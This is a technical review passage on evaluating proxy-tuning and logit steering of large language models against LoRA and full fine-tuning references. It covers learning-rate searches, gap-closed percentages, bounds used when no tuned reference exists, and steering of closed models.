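Liu and colleagues suggest that LoRA does well when the tuning data resemble what the base model would already write. Trivia answers are short and close in style to the base model's. GSM solutions are long and follow odd conventions, such as putting intermediate equations in angle brackets. This could explain why LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning on TriviaQA and falls behind on GSM, but not why it leads by 12.2 points on TriviaQA. If both methods can learn to give short answers, something else must have lowered full fine-tuning's score.

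Forgetting is a plausible cause, because TriviaQA mostly tests facts that the model learned in pretraining. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it forget facts it did know. Even the 70B LoRA model misses a quarter of the test questions, so the training questions probably include thousands of facts that were new to the model. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) finds that tuning five Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on more than a certain amount of data moved their output probabilities sharply away from the base models' and lowered their accuracy on factual questions, especially when the data covered facts the models had barely learned.

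LoRA seems to do less of this damage. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* confirms an earlier finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. Forgetting less would help more on trivia than on word problems, which fits the pattern in the table. But nobody has checked which facts the fully tuned 70B model lost, and a lower learning rate or a single pass through the data might have preserved them.

Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama-2-13B. They trained with both methods on four tasks, and LoRA scored higher on three of them:

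| Task | Base | Steered, 7B expert | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.90 | 39.34 | 47.23 | 41.54 |
| TriviaQA | 36.44 | 57.11 | 56.36 | 61.89 |
| News summarization | 8.94 | 15.31 | 15.50 | 17.18 |
| MMLU | 51.25 | 57.15 | 57.94 | 60.46 |

On TriviaQA, their dynamic version of steering closes 103.8% of the gap to full fine-tuning but 81.2% of the gap to LoRA. Taking the better reference for each task lowers their five-task average from 93.4% to 80.1%. (For TruthfulQA, the fifth task, the only reference is Meta's chat model.)

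Both papers use the same learning rates, LoRA rank and number of examples per step, so this is not independent evidence about the settings. The main difference in training is that Fan and colleagues made three passes through the data instead of two. Their LoRA model scores nine points higher on GSM than the 13B LoRA model in the proxy-tuning paper, while their fully tuned model scores four points lower. The prompts may differ too, but these results would make sense if two passes were too few for LoRA on such a small dataset.

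### Whether a better expert would restore the share

The 58.1% on TriviaQA is not a fair measure of how well steering transfers what the expert learned. The 7B expert went through the same full fine-tuning as the 70B reference that scored 63.1%, so whatever lowered the reference's score may have weakened the expert too. If tuning made the expert assign lower probability to facts it had already learned, the correction would pass some of that loss on to the steered model, even though the large model's weights never changed. The 97.8% is still the right figure for a matched comparison, because it compares two models tuned in the same way.

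A better-tuned expert might therefore raise the steered score as well. To keep the share the same, the steered score must rise by R points for every point the reference gains. On TriviaQA the reference gains 12.2 points, so the steered score would have to rise by 11.9, from 62.7 to 74.6. If it rose by only 5 points, steering would close about 75% of the gap to the LoRA model.

A rise of 11.9 points seems unlikely. LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning on TriviaQA was 6.5 points at 13B and 12.2 at 70B, so it may be even smaller at 7B. Two model sizes are little to extrapolate from, so finding out would require training a 7B expert with LoRA and steering with it. That would take far less compute than the existing 70B runs.

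The GSM results show that steering can fall short of direct tuning even when both models have the same training. Over 99.7% of the steered models' solutions state the final answer after four hash symbols, a convention that only the expert had learned, so the format transferred almost perfectly. The steered 70B model still scores 14 points below the fully tuned one, so the loss must be in the problem-solving.

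None of this changes much for someone who can train the 70B model with LoRA. They can get 75.3% on TriviaQA instead of 62.7%, and the same expert's matched share of 97.8% does not reflect this difference.

### What an adequate search involves

Recent comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning show how much a reference can gain from a learning-rate search. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained models with 400 million weights to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. When they used the same search to choose both methods' learning rates on one of their two models, the difference disappeared. The comparison was careful, with up to 15 random seeds and a threshold set in advance for how small a difference would count as equal, but the models are tiny compared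 with Llama-2-70B.

The effect can be much larger. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tuned the 1B version of Google's Gemma 3 on math problems at twelve learning rates. With 128 examples per step, ordinary LoRA scored 13.7% at a rate of 0.00011, 20.3% at 0.0011, and almost zero at 0.0036. As an invented example, suppose the base model scored 2% and a steered model 13%. Steering would then close 94% of the gap to the model trained at 0.00011, but only 60% of the gap to the one trained at 0.0011.

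Few papers do such a search. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that propose improvements to LoRA, and 46 of them used a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned the learning rate, the number of examples per step (the batch size) and the rank together. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each method, ordinary LoRA and the newer variants scored within 1 to 2 points of each other, including on Llama-2-7B and 13B. Someone building a reference can therefore use ordinary LoRA and spend the effort on the learning rate. Lee and colleagues recommend tuning the learning rate first, at a small or medium batch size, because changing the batch size adds little once the rate is right.

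Full fine-tuning and LoRA work best at different learning rates. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the two methods, searching for the best rate separately in each condition. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. With the right rates, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided it was applied to all layers and had enough trainable weights for the amount of data. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* warns that people often keep their old rate when they switch to LoRA.

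By these standards, the learning rate for the LoRA runs in the proxy-tuning paper was probably too low. It was only five times the rate for full fine-tuning, while Thinking Machines suggests about 15 times for runs of around 100 steps or fewer. The GSM run had 117 steps. The runs also used a LoRA scaling factor of 16 instead of the 32 in the company's experiments, which halves the first updates at any given learning rate. The batch size of 128 may also have hurt LoRA, since the same experiments found that large batches can hurt it more than full fine-tuning. The LoRA model's 63.0% on GSM at 70B could therefore be well below what LoRA can reach, and a better run might beat the 67.9% from full fine-tuning.

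The findings also cast doubt on the fully tuned TriviaQA model. If well-tuned LoRA and full fine-tuning should perform about equally on a dataset of this size, a 12.2-point difference means that at least one was poorly tuned, probably the one with the lower score. However, for supervised training, Thinking Machines measured how well the models predict text, not how many questions they answer correctly. Two models could predict text equally well on average and still differ in how many rare facts they have learned.

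A single learning rate is also unlikely to suit every model size. Thinking Machines fitted a formula that predicts the best rate from the width of a model's layers, whereas Liu and colleagues list one rate for the 7B, 13B and 70B models. LoRA's rank may matter too. According to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, the best rate shifts whenever the rank changes. Thinking Machines found that the best rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, but that result depends on dividing the LoRA update by the rank, which not every implementation does.

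For Llama-2-70B on TriviaQA, a reasonable search might proceed as follows:

1. Set aside some of the training questions for choosing settings, so that the test questions play no part in the choice.
2. Train with LoRA on all layers at four or five rates around 0.0002, each two or three times the one before.
3. If the highest or lowest rate wins, extend the range in that direction.
4. Save the model after each pass through the data, since the last version may not be the best.
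5. Do the same for full fine-tuning around 0.00002, if the budget allows.
6. Repeat the best run with another random seed, and test the result once.

A team without the compute to search for a learning rate at 70B can search at 7B and 13B and use the trend to predict a good rate for the larger model. If it has the compute for only one method at 70B, LoRA is probably the better choice for a dataset this small.

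The second seed matters because one run can be lucky or unlucky. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation in which comparisons of two training methods, with one run per method, missed three out of four real improvements and reported a false one about a tenth of the time. They also cite evidence that the ranking of two models can depend on how many settings are tried for each. This is a particular danger for steering research, because trying twenty settings is easier for a 7B expert than for a 70B reference. A fair comparison gives both the same number of trials. If that is too expensive, the paper should at least state how many trials each model had.

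### When the steered model beats the reference

A share above 100% has several possible explanations. Steering may have preserved knowledge that any direct tuning would erase, or this tuning run may have damaged the reference. The test may reward the small expert's cautious style, or the difference may be due to chance. Only preserved knowledge would be an advantage of steering over well-executed direct tuning.

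Fan and colleagues' TriviaQA scores work out to 103.8% because the steered model leads full fine-tuning by 0.75 points. That lead could be noise, since it is only slightly more than one standard error if the test had the usual 11,313 questions. If it is real, it reflects a weak reference, because LoRA, which also tunes the large model directly, scores almost five points above the steered model. Direct tuning therefore didn't have to lose the facts that full fine-tuning lost.

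The steered models score higher on truthfulness than the directly tuned model on open-ended TruthfulQA, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that steering may preserve knowledge better than direct tuning. However, TruthfulQA counts a refusal to answer as truthful because it contains no false statement, so a model can seem more truthful by declining to answer more often. The main score guards against this by also requiring an answer to be informative.

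| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both | Truthful but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered 13B | 90.5 | 91.4 | 82.0 | 8.5 |
| 13B chat | 87.3 | 93.0 | 80.4 | 6.9 |
| Steered 70B | 92.3 | 92.8 | 85.1 | 7.2 |
| 70B chat | 85.8 | 93.8 | 79.6 | 6.2 |

The last column shows the share of answers that are truthful but uninformative. At 13B, such answers account for half of the steered model's 3.2-point lead in truthfulness. The other 1.6 points have a standard error of about 1.9, so they could easily be due to chance.

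At 70B, they account for only 1.0 point of the 6.5-point lead. The other 5.5 points come from answers that the judges considered both truthful and informative, and the standard error is again about 1.9. This surplus is probably real, at least as far as the two GPT-3 judges can be trusted, and outright refusals don't explain it. (The paper's text puts the loss of informativeness at 1.0 points for 13B and 1.4 for 70B, but the scores in its table give 1.6 and 1.0.)

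A subtler kind of caution might raise a model's score on TruthfulQA. The benchmark asks about common misconceptions, so a model that habitually disputes the premise of a question will often be right. Liu and colleagues found that the words whose probability increased most with steering in the 13B model's answers appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "depending on several factors". An answer built from such phrases can count as truthful and informative even if the model has little knowledge of the subject.

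The multiple-choice version helps separate style from knowledge because the model only has to pick the right option. On this version, the 70B chat model beats the steered one by 9.1 points, almost four standard errors. If direct tuning had erased facts that steering preserved, the steered model should have done better on these questions. But choosing among lettered options is a separate skill, and the chat model may be better at it.

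*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a tuned model may answer fewer factual questions correctly. The model may have lost the facts, or it may still recognize them but fail to produce them in an open-ended answer. It may also give correct answers in a form that the metric misses. The 70B chat model recognizes the right answer more often than the steered model does, so lost knowledge is the least likely explanation for its lower open-ended score.

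The test of steering strength supports the same conclusion, because truthfulness kept rising as Liu and colleagues steered the output further from the large base model. If the truthful answers came from knowledge preserved in the base model, stronger steering should eventually have made them rarer. The 7B chat expert alone also does about as well as the 70B chat model on the open-ended questions, so the 121.4% at 70B is weak evidence that steering preserves a large model's knowledge.

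### LLMdoctor and a lead of half a point

A later paper, *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026), claims more prominently to beat direct tuning. It trains a small model to steer a large one toward answers that people prefer. The method prompts a model once to be helpful and once to be lazy, then measures how much the probability of each token in an existing answer differs between the two prompts. Tokens with a large difference get a reward if people preferred the answer and a penalty if they rejected it. The small model learns from these token-level scores. During generation, the method multiplies the small model's probabilities by the large model's, much as in GenARM, with no anti-expert.

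Shen and colleagues use a 7B model to steer Tulu2-70B, as in the GenARM experiments. Their reference is the same 70B model after DPO on the same preference data. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, the steered model wins 82.5% of comparisons with Tulu2-7B and the DPO model wins 82.0%, after adjustment for answer length. They conclude that their method surpasses fully fine-tuned DPO models at every size they tested.

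At 70B, the lead of 0.5 points equals about four of the 805 instructions. If each comparison is a win or a loss, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.9 points. This figure is approximate because the win rates are adjusted for length, and comparing the two models instruction by instruction would probably reduce the error. But the error would have to fall to about a quarter of a point for the lead to be convincing. As with GenARM, the weak 7B opponent also brings the two win rates closer together.

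It is also unclear how the reference was trained. Shen and colleagues describe the DPO baseline as full fine-tuning, but their appendix lists LoRA with a rank of 16 among the settings common to all baselines. The appendix also gives two learning rates, 0.000005 in those common settings and 0.0005 for DPO in the main experiments. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with 16 examples per step, LoRA scored 20.0% at its best learning rate, 11.2% at a tenth of that rate and 1.5% at ten times that rate. DPO is a different kind of training, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But when two rates differ by a factor of 100, one of them is almost certainly a poor choice, and readers can't tell which one produced the 82.0%. Shen and colleagues say they took each baseline's settings from its original paper or tuned them on held-out data.

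Even a modest improvement to the reference could change the conclusion. If the unsteered 70B model won 70% of comparisons (an invented figure), steering would close 104% of the gap to the DPO model. If better tuning raised the DPO model's win rate to 85%, steering would close only 83% of the gap.

The results with models of equal size suggest that preserved knowledge isn't the explanation. In a separate test on 300 prompts, Shen and colleagues steered a 7B model with their method and compared it with a 7B DPO model. Counting ties as half a win, their method won 61.0% of comparisons. Their reported error of ±0.3 points is too small to include the variation from choosing 300 prompts. That variation alone gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, but the lead is still clear. No large model's knowledge is involved here, so either their training signal is better than DPO's or this DPO model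 was poorly tuned. Both explanations could also apply at 70B.

A stronger check on the 70B result would compare the steered model with Tulu2-DPO-70B, the released model that served as the reference for GenARM. Scoring Tulu2-DPO-70B on the same 805 instructions would require no training, and would show whether the steered model can beat a DPO model from other developers who had a strong incentive to tune it well.

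## What can be claimed when no tuned large model exists

When Liu and colleagues first published their proxy-tuning results in January 2024, they had no directly tuned 70B model for programming because, as they noted, CodeLlama-70B was not available. They had steered Llama-2-70B with a 7B expert from Code Llama, Meta's family of Llama-2 models further trained on code. The steered model solved 70.7% of the problems on CodexEval and 50.6% on DS-1000, and the paper printed both scores in bold as the best at that size.

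Meta then released the missing model, and a later version of the paper includes it. The model scores 89.2% on CodexEval and 67.6% on DS-1000, so steering had closed only 32.0% and 28.3% of the gap. The original scores were correct, but the only other 70B model compared was the untuned one, and beating it is weak evidence that steering comes close to direct tuning.

The new reference is not matched for amount of training, however. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) trained the 7B, 13B and 34B models on 500 billion tokens, mostly code, and months later trained the 70B model on a trillion tokens of the same data. Liu and colleagues used versions trained on a further 100 billion tokens, mostly Python. Some of the reference's lead over the steered model could therefore come from the 70B model's longer training.

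The scores at the other sizes help estimate how much. They come from HumanEval, which Liu and colleagues call CodexEval, with the same scoring.

| Size | Tokens in the first stage of code training | Llama 2 | Code Llama - Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 500 billion | 25.2 | 70.3 |
| 13B | 500 billion | 34.8 | 77.4 |
| 34B | 500 billion | 47.0 | 82.8 |
| 70B | 1 trillion | 59.4 | 89.3 |

Between 13B and 34B, the Python models gain 3.9 points for each doubling in size. At that rate, a 70B model trained on 500 billion tokens would score about 87%, and steering would close 35% of the gap to it instead of 32%. Even if such a model did no better than the 34B one, steering would close only 42% of the gap, so the extra training explains little of the shortfall.

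The 34B model was already public in January 2024, and it scores about 12 points higher than the steered 70B model. The 13B model, which was in Liu and colleagues' own table, also beats the steered 70B model on both tests, with 78.6% on CodexEval and 56.9% on DS-1000. Each of the 13B model's leads is less than two standard errors, because the tests have only 164 and 200 problems.

### Why the 13B result was a poor forecast

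The percentage at a smaller size can be a poor substitute for a missing percentage at a larger one. In January 2024, Liu and colleagues' code experiments had a proper reference only at 13B. The percentages at 70B were about half as large as those at 13B.

| | CodexEval, 13B | CodexEval, 70B | DS-1000, 13B | DS-1000, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.7 | 62.0 | 26.2 | 43.9 |
| 7B expert | 68.9 | 68.9 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
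| Steered | 65.7 | 70.7 | 42.8 | 50.6 |
| Directly tuned | 78.6 | 89.2 | 56.9 | 67.6 |
| Gap closed by the expert alone | 78.4% | 25.4% | 89.3% | 40.9% |
| Gap closed by steering | 71.3% | 32.0% | 54.1% | 28.3% |

On CodexEval, the 70B base model scores 28.3 points higher than the 13B base model, and the tuned 70B model scores 10.6 points higher than the tuned 13B model. With the same 7B expert in both experiments, the steered score rises by only 5.0 points. The percentage at 13B was high mostly because the expert is much better at programming than the 13B base model. The 70B base model is nearly as good as the expert, so the expert can improve it less, while direct tuning still adds 27.2 points.

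A simple check would have exposed the problem before the reference appeared. If steering closed 71.3% of the gap at 70B as well, a gain of 8.7 points would imply that a tuned 70B model scores 74.2%, which is lower than the tuned 13B model's 78.6%. The same calculation for DS-1000 implies a score of 56.3%, slightly below the 13B model's. A tuned 70B model is unlikely to program worse than a tuned 13B model from the same family, so steering probably closed less than 71.3% of the gap at 70B.

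Code is the worst case in the proxy-tuning paper, but it isn't the only bad one. Across all nine measures with a reference at both sizes, the share of the gap closed falls from 13B to 70B on five and rises on four, typically by about 16 percentage points. The direction of the change is also hard to predict. On TriviaQA, the steered 70B model beat the 7B expert by 6.9 points and closed nearly the whole gap to the fully fine-tuned model, even though the steered 13B model scored only 0.1 points above the same expert, which seemed to suggest that the large model adds nothing.

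Results at a smaller size are still worth reporting because they show whether the method works when a reference is available. Extrapolating the scores separately is safer than extrapolating their ratio. In the CodexEval data, the steered model stays within about three points of the 7B expert at both sizes, so a prediction that the steered 70B model would score about as well as the expert would have been nearly right.

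### Limits on a percentage that nobody can calculate

Even without a reference, simple arithmetic can sometimes narrow down the share of the gap closed. As before, B is the base model's score, P the steered model's and D the missing reference's. No model can score above 100%, so if steering improves on the base model and direct tuning would too,

gap closed ≥ (P − B) ÷ (100 − B).

An upper limit needs one assumption, that the missing reference would score at least as high as some tuned model that already exists. If that model's score is S, and S is above B, then

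gap closed ≤ (P − B) ÷ (S − B).

A smaller model with the same tuning is a natural choice for S. For the code results, the tuned 13B model would have given the following limits in January 2024:

| Test | Lower limit | Upper limit | Share once the 70B reference appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval | 22.9% | 52.4% | 32.0% |
| DS-1000 | 11.9% | 51.5% | 28.3% |

Both ranges are wide, but they exclude the 13B percentages. On CodexEval, using the 34B model's published score as the value of S lowers the upper limit to 42%. That score comes from a different evaluation, but the two papers' CodexEval scores differ by less than three points for the models they both tested.

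Both limits have sampling error. The upper limit also assumes that a larger model does at least as well as a smaller one with the same training, which is not always true. In the RAST experiments, the 14B model did worse than the 7B model on AIME24. The lower limit doesn't depend on this assumption, but it is not very informative when the base score is low. When Ouyang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B, its MATH500 accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.1%. This gives a lower limit of 9%, which is compatible with almost any degree of success.

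A high lower limit also doesn't prove that the large model contributed much. On GSM8K, the same steered model improves from 56.1% to 82.2%, so steering closes at least 59% of the gap to any tuned model that scores higher than the base. The small expert might close most of that by itself.

### Stand-in references

When no tuned large model exists, some papers use the nearest available model as the reference. Mitchell and colleagues did this for one of their three model families, where they steered Llama-1-65B with a 7B model from Vicuna, a family of chatbots fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The largest Vicuna model has 33 billion weights, so their scale runs from the 7B Vicuna model at 0% to the 33B one at 100%.

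"An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models" describes the small and large tuned models as "essentially lower and upper bounds on performance." A tuned 33B model is a weak upper bound for a 65B model, especially on factuality, which the paper's results tie mainly to the scale of pretraining. A tuned 65B model would probably make fewer factual errors, which would widen the gap between the bounds and lower the share of it that steering recovers.

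Using the 33B Vicuna model in place of a 65B one probably has a modest effect on the published average of nearly 70%, because the average combines three families. With invented figures, if the share were 70% in each family and a 65B Vicuna model improved on the 7B one by a quarter more than the 33B model does, the Llama-1 share would fall to 56% and the average to about 65%. Leaving Llama-1 out of the average would avoid the problem, since Llama-2 and Falcon both have tuned models of the right size.

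When another model stands in for the missing tuned large model, a smaller one usually makes steering look better than it is, while one with extra training, such as CodeLlama-70B, makes the transfer look worse. Readers can roughly correct for this if the paper names the substitute, as Mitchell and colleagues do.

Fan and colleagues had LoRA results for Llama-2-13B on four tasks but not on TruthfulQA, so they used the full fine-tuning score there, which makes the two methods tie on that task by construction. LoRA leads full fine-tuning by an average of 1.0 point on the other four tasks and by 0.8 points across all five. The difference is small, and it doesn't affect the headline percentages, which use full fine-tuning as the reference. Leaving the cell blank and averaging over four tasks would still have been clearer.

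### References missing from the comparison or the headline

In other cases a suitable model exists, but the paper doesn't use it. When Hayase and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with a 1B pair from OLMo 2, they compared the result only with the large base model and the small expert. They cite the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 papers for the small pair's tuning recipe. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed the Tülu 3 recipe, also applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and released the result as Tülu 3 8B.

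Tülu 3 8B would be a near match. It starts from the same base model that Hayase and colleagues steered, and its training is closely related to the small expert's, although OLMo 2 appears to use a modified recipe with some different data. Scoring Tülu 3 8B with the same prompts would require no training and would replace a wide range with a measured percentage. For now, the lower limit is 48% on GSM8K, where steering raises accuracy from 55.3% to 76.6%.

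The comparison would also test one of the applications that Hayase and colleagues suggest, in which researchers could use steering to try a tuning recipe on many base models without training any of them. For this to work, the steered scores would have to rank the base models in roughly the same order as the tuned scores, though the values could differ. Checking that requires directly tuned versions of several base models, and Tülu 3 8B could be the first.

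*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* does include tuned references, although its abstract mentions only gains over the untuned model. Its method, ThinkLogit, applies the proxy-tuning rule to Qwen2.5-32B, with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the small expert. The expert learned to write long solutions from examples written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The evaluation covers three math competitions, the hardest problems in MATH500, graduate-level science questions and programming. Each score averages eight attempts per problem.

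| Model | Average over six tests | Share of the gap closed by steering, with this model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Small expert, 1.5B | 33.1 | |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untuned | 35.0 | |
| Qwen2.5-32B, steered | 42.5 | |
| s1.1-32B, tuned on 1,000 examples | 51.7 | 45% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, tuned on 800,000 examples | 60.2 | 30% |

The headline figure of 21.5% is the increase from 35.0 to 42.5, divided by 35.0. This relative gain depends heavily on the base model's score. It is 131% on the 2025 AIME competition, where the base model solves 8.3% of the problems, and 9% on AMC23, where it solves 57.2%. Steering also reduces the average error rate by about 12%. None of these numbers measures how close the steered model comes to a tuned one.

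Of the two shares, 30% is closer to a matched comparison, because both R1-Distill models learned from R1's solutions, whereas s1.1-32B was trained on a much smaller dataset. However, the 1.5B expert started from a math-specialized version of Qwen, and the 32B reference probably did not. The evaluation also cuts off every answer at 8,192 tokens, which may hold back the tuned models because they tend to write long solutions. A longer limit could therefore lower the shares. The paper fairly describes the result as recovering a significant portion of the benefit of full fine-tuning, but the abstract would be more informative if it included the 30%.

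ThinkLogit also has a variant for which a matched reference is hard to define. It trains the small expert further on pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, where the small expert wrote one and the 32B model wrote the other. This teaches the expert to fix the large model's mistakes and leave its correct answers alone. The average rises to 43.5, although the programming score falls from 54.1% to 52.4%. Tuning the large model on the same pairs would serve a different purpose, because the pairs are meant to make two models work well together. For a method like this, the strongest reference makes more sense than a matched one.

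The same distinction applies to Llama-3.1-70B in the RAST paper. The paper reports no recovery rate for this model because the collection that supplied its other references has no tuned 70B model. Omitting the rate was better than inventing a reference. But only the matched reference was missing, since Meta had released an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B that would have shown what a user could already download.

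### What to report in place of the percentage

Without a tuned large model, the most useful substitute is the gain in points over both the large base model and the small expert. The main ThinkLogit results are a good example, with each gain measured from whichever of the two models scores higher. Measured this way, the average gain is 5.0 points instead of 7.5. On the 2025 AIME, the steered model beats the base model by 10.9 points but the 1.5B expert by only 0.4.

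Many other results lack the expert's score, even though getting it takes no training. RAST's experiments with Llama-3.1-70B omit it. The omission matters most on GSM8K, where steering gains 26.1 points, compared with at most 6.9 on any of the other five tests. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the problems used to train the 8B expert may explain the unusually large gains on GSM8K and MATH500. If so, the expert alone might do nearly as well on GSM8K as the steered 70B model. In their programming tests, a 7B expert raises a 14B Qwen model's average score from 62.1% to 66.5%, but the expert's own score is again missing.

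A gain over the base model can be misleading when the expert is strong, as ThinkLogit's results with a larger expert show. Replacing the 1.5B expert with a 7B one raises the steered model's AIME24 score from 22.5% to 35.8%, which closes 68% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Without the 7B expert's own score, we can't tell whether the steered 32B model does better or worse than the expert alone.

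Gains should also be reported with an estimate of error. In two further ThinkLogit experiments, small experts trained by reinforcement learning steered Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. No 32B model with matching training was available for comparison. The steered models beat both the base model and the expert on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, with gains over the base model of 1.7 to 2.9 points. Each competition has 30 problems, so even the largest gain is less than one extra problem solved per attempt. Four gains in the same direction are encouraging, but they are too small to show that steering reproduces the effect of reinforcement learning at 32B.

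A paper should also compare steering with prompting, especially when there is no tuned reference, because a weak base score is then easy to mistake for a large effect of steering. Hayase and colleagues' two accuracy tests show why. On GSM8K, every prompt included five worked examples, so the gain of 21.3 points is over a base model that already had examples to follow. On MMLU, the prompt had no examples, and the base model scored 27.8%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it failed to answer in the expected form. Steering raised the score to 59.5%, but a few examples in the prompt might have achieved much of that gain too. The GSM8K result is therefore better evidence for steering, although its gain is smaller.

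The ThinkLogit paper tests two ways of getting longer reasoning without a second model. One puts a single long worked solution in the prompt. The other, called budget forcing, replaces the token that would end the answer with a word such as "Wait", so the model keeps going. Both made the answers longer, but they were generally less accurate than ThinkLogit and sometimes less accurate than the unmodified model. Budget forcing often led to repetition. These comparisons support the claim that steering does more than lengthen the output. They don't rule out that several shorter examples would work better than one long one, and the paper tested budget forcing on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B because the base model did badly with it.

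Finally, a paper can name the best tuned model that exists, whatever its size, and give its score. Finding one in a different model family may take some searching. ThinkLogit also used its Qwen expert to steer three instruction-tuned models from other developers, and MATH500 accuracy rose by up to 25.9 points. It reports no reference for any of the three, but DeepSeek appears to have trained one of them, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on R1's solutions and released the result, which would be close to a matched reference.

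## When tuning the large model directly is infeasible

Researchers usually recommend steering for people who can't tune a large model themselves, but a researcher evaluating the method may still be able to get the tuned model to use as a reference. Four obstacles can prevent direct tuning, and they differ in who is left without that reference.

| Obstacle | The user | The evaluator |
|---|---|---|
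| Closed weights | Has no reference, unless the provider offers fine-tuning | Has none for the closed model, but can test the method on an open one |
| Too little compute or memory | Has no reference | Can train one on larger machines, or use a released model |
| Private data that can't leave a device | Has no reference | Can train one on public data that stands in for the private data |
| Cost that is merely unattractive | Could train one | Could train one |

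Only closed weights can leave both evaluators and users without a tuned version of the model they care about. When the obstacle is limited hardware or private data, someone with more hardware or public data can train the reference once, and later users can rely on the resulting percentage.

### Closed weights

Liu and colleagues steered one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, through its API, which returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. The API also began a new response with every request and couldn't continue a partial answer, so they could steer only answers that were one token long.

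They therefore used 3,531 multiple-choice questions about the news, dated from June 2022 to December 2023. GPT-3.5's training data reportedly ended in September 2021. Only the probabilities of the letters A to D mattered, so the different vocabularies of GPT-3.5 and the small Llama-2 models were not a problem. They excluded the 1.8% of questions for which none of the four letters was among the top five tokens.

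The small expert was Llama-2-7B further trained on news articles, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Steering GPT-3.5 with it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain is small but statistically clear, and it came from two models that were both much worse at the task than GPT-3.5.

But the expert had an unrealistic advantage. Liu and colleagues searched Google for ten articles on each test question and trained the expert on them. They call this an "oracle" expert and note that a realistic one would learn from general web text written after 2021. A user who had the right ten articles could instead paste them into GPT-3.5's prompt, which might well improve results by more than 2.3 points. They didn't test this.

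It has no tuned reference either, and the lower limit on the share of the gap closed is only 2.3 ÷ 45.8, or 5%. OpenAI appears to have begun offering fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, so a tuned reference may have been possible. Its training would not have matched the expert's, because the service took example conversations and the expert learned from plain articles.

Access to closed models varies between providers and can change with any release. *KnowProxy* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes the output probabilities of large models as often inaccessible or unstable. Its method avoids them by prompting the large model for written knowledge and reasoning and training the small model on that text. A paper that calls a model impossible to tune should name the version and the date, because the provider may later open it to fine-tuning or stop returning probabilities.

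### An open model in place of a closed one

An evaluator can treat an open model as if its weights were closed, then tune it directly to see how much performance is lost without access to the weights. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) does this with four pairs of models on eleven tests of classification, question answering and inference.

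Their method changes how the small expert learns. In proxy-tuning, the expert trains alone and meets the large model only when the two generate text together. Consistent proxy tuning, which He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CPT*, introduced, trains the expert as part of the combination. The training loss applies to

small expert + α × (large model − small anti-expert),

and only the expert's weights change. The expert thus learns whatever correction makes the sum come out right. The drawback is that training needs the large model's output for every example, and a closed model charges for each call.

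Xie and colleagues replace most of those calls with predictions. They select about 1% of the training examples, chosen to differ from each other, and query the large model for its logits on those. They then predict the logits for the remaining examples with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a function from a few known points and measures how uncertain each estimate is. The method calls the large model only when that uncertainty is high. On average, it makes 1.4% to 1.6% as many calls as consistent proxy tuning.

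The next table gives average accuracy over the eleven tests. The small models were Llama-2-7B, version 0.1 of the same Mistral model, Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

| Large model | Untuned | Small model, tuned alone | Proxy-tuning | Few-call method | Large model, full fine-tuning | Gap closed, proxy-tuning | Gap closed, few-call method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 88.6 | 88.8% | 94.7% |
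| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 92.1 | 92.6 | −10.8% | 94.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 94.1 | 55.3% | 89.5% |

Plain proxy-tuning scores below the small tuned model in every row. With Qwen3 it also scores below the untuned large model, so a user would have done better with either model alone. The few-call method beats the small tuned model by 1.3 to 1.7 points in three of the four families and scores slightly below it with Mistral.

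The range from 88.8% to −10.8% suggests that an open stand-in can be a poor guide to a closed model. Llama-2-13B is only pretrained and does badly on these tests without tuning. The other three models could already follow instructions or reason at length, as can commercial models like GPT-3.5. The Llama-2 percentage is therefore probably the worst guide to a closed chat model, even though most of the evidence for proxy-tuning comes from that family. To predict how steering will work on a closed model, an evaluator should use an instruction-tuned stand-in and give the method only the access that the real API provides, such as the top five probabilities.

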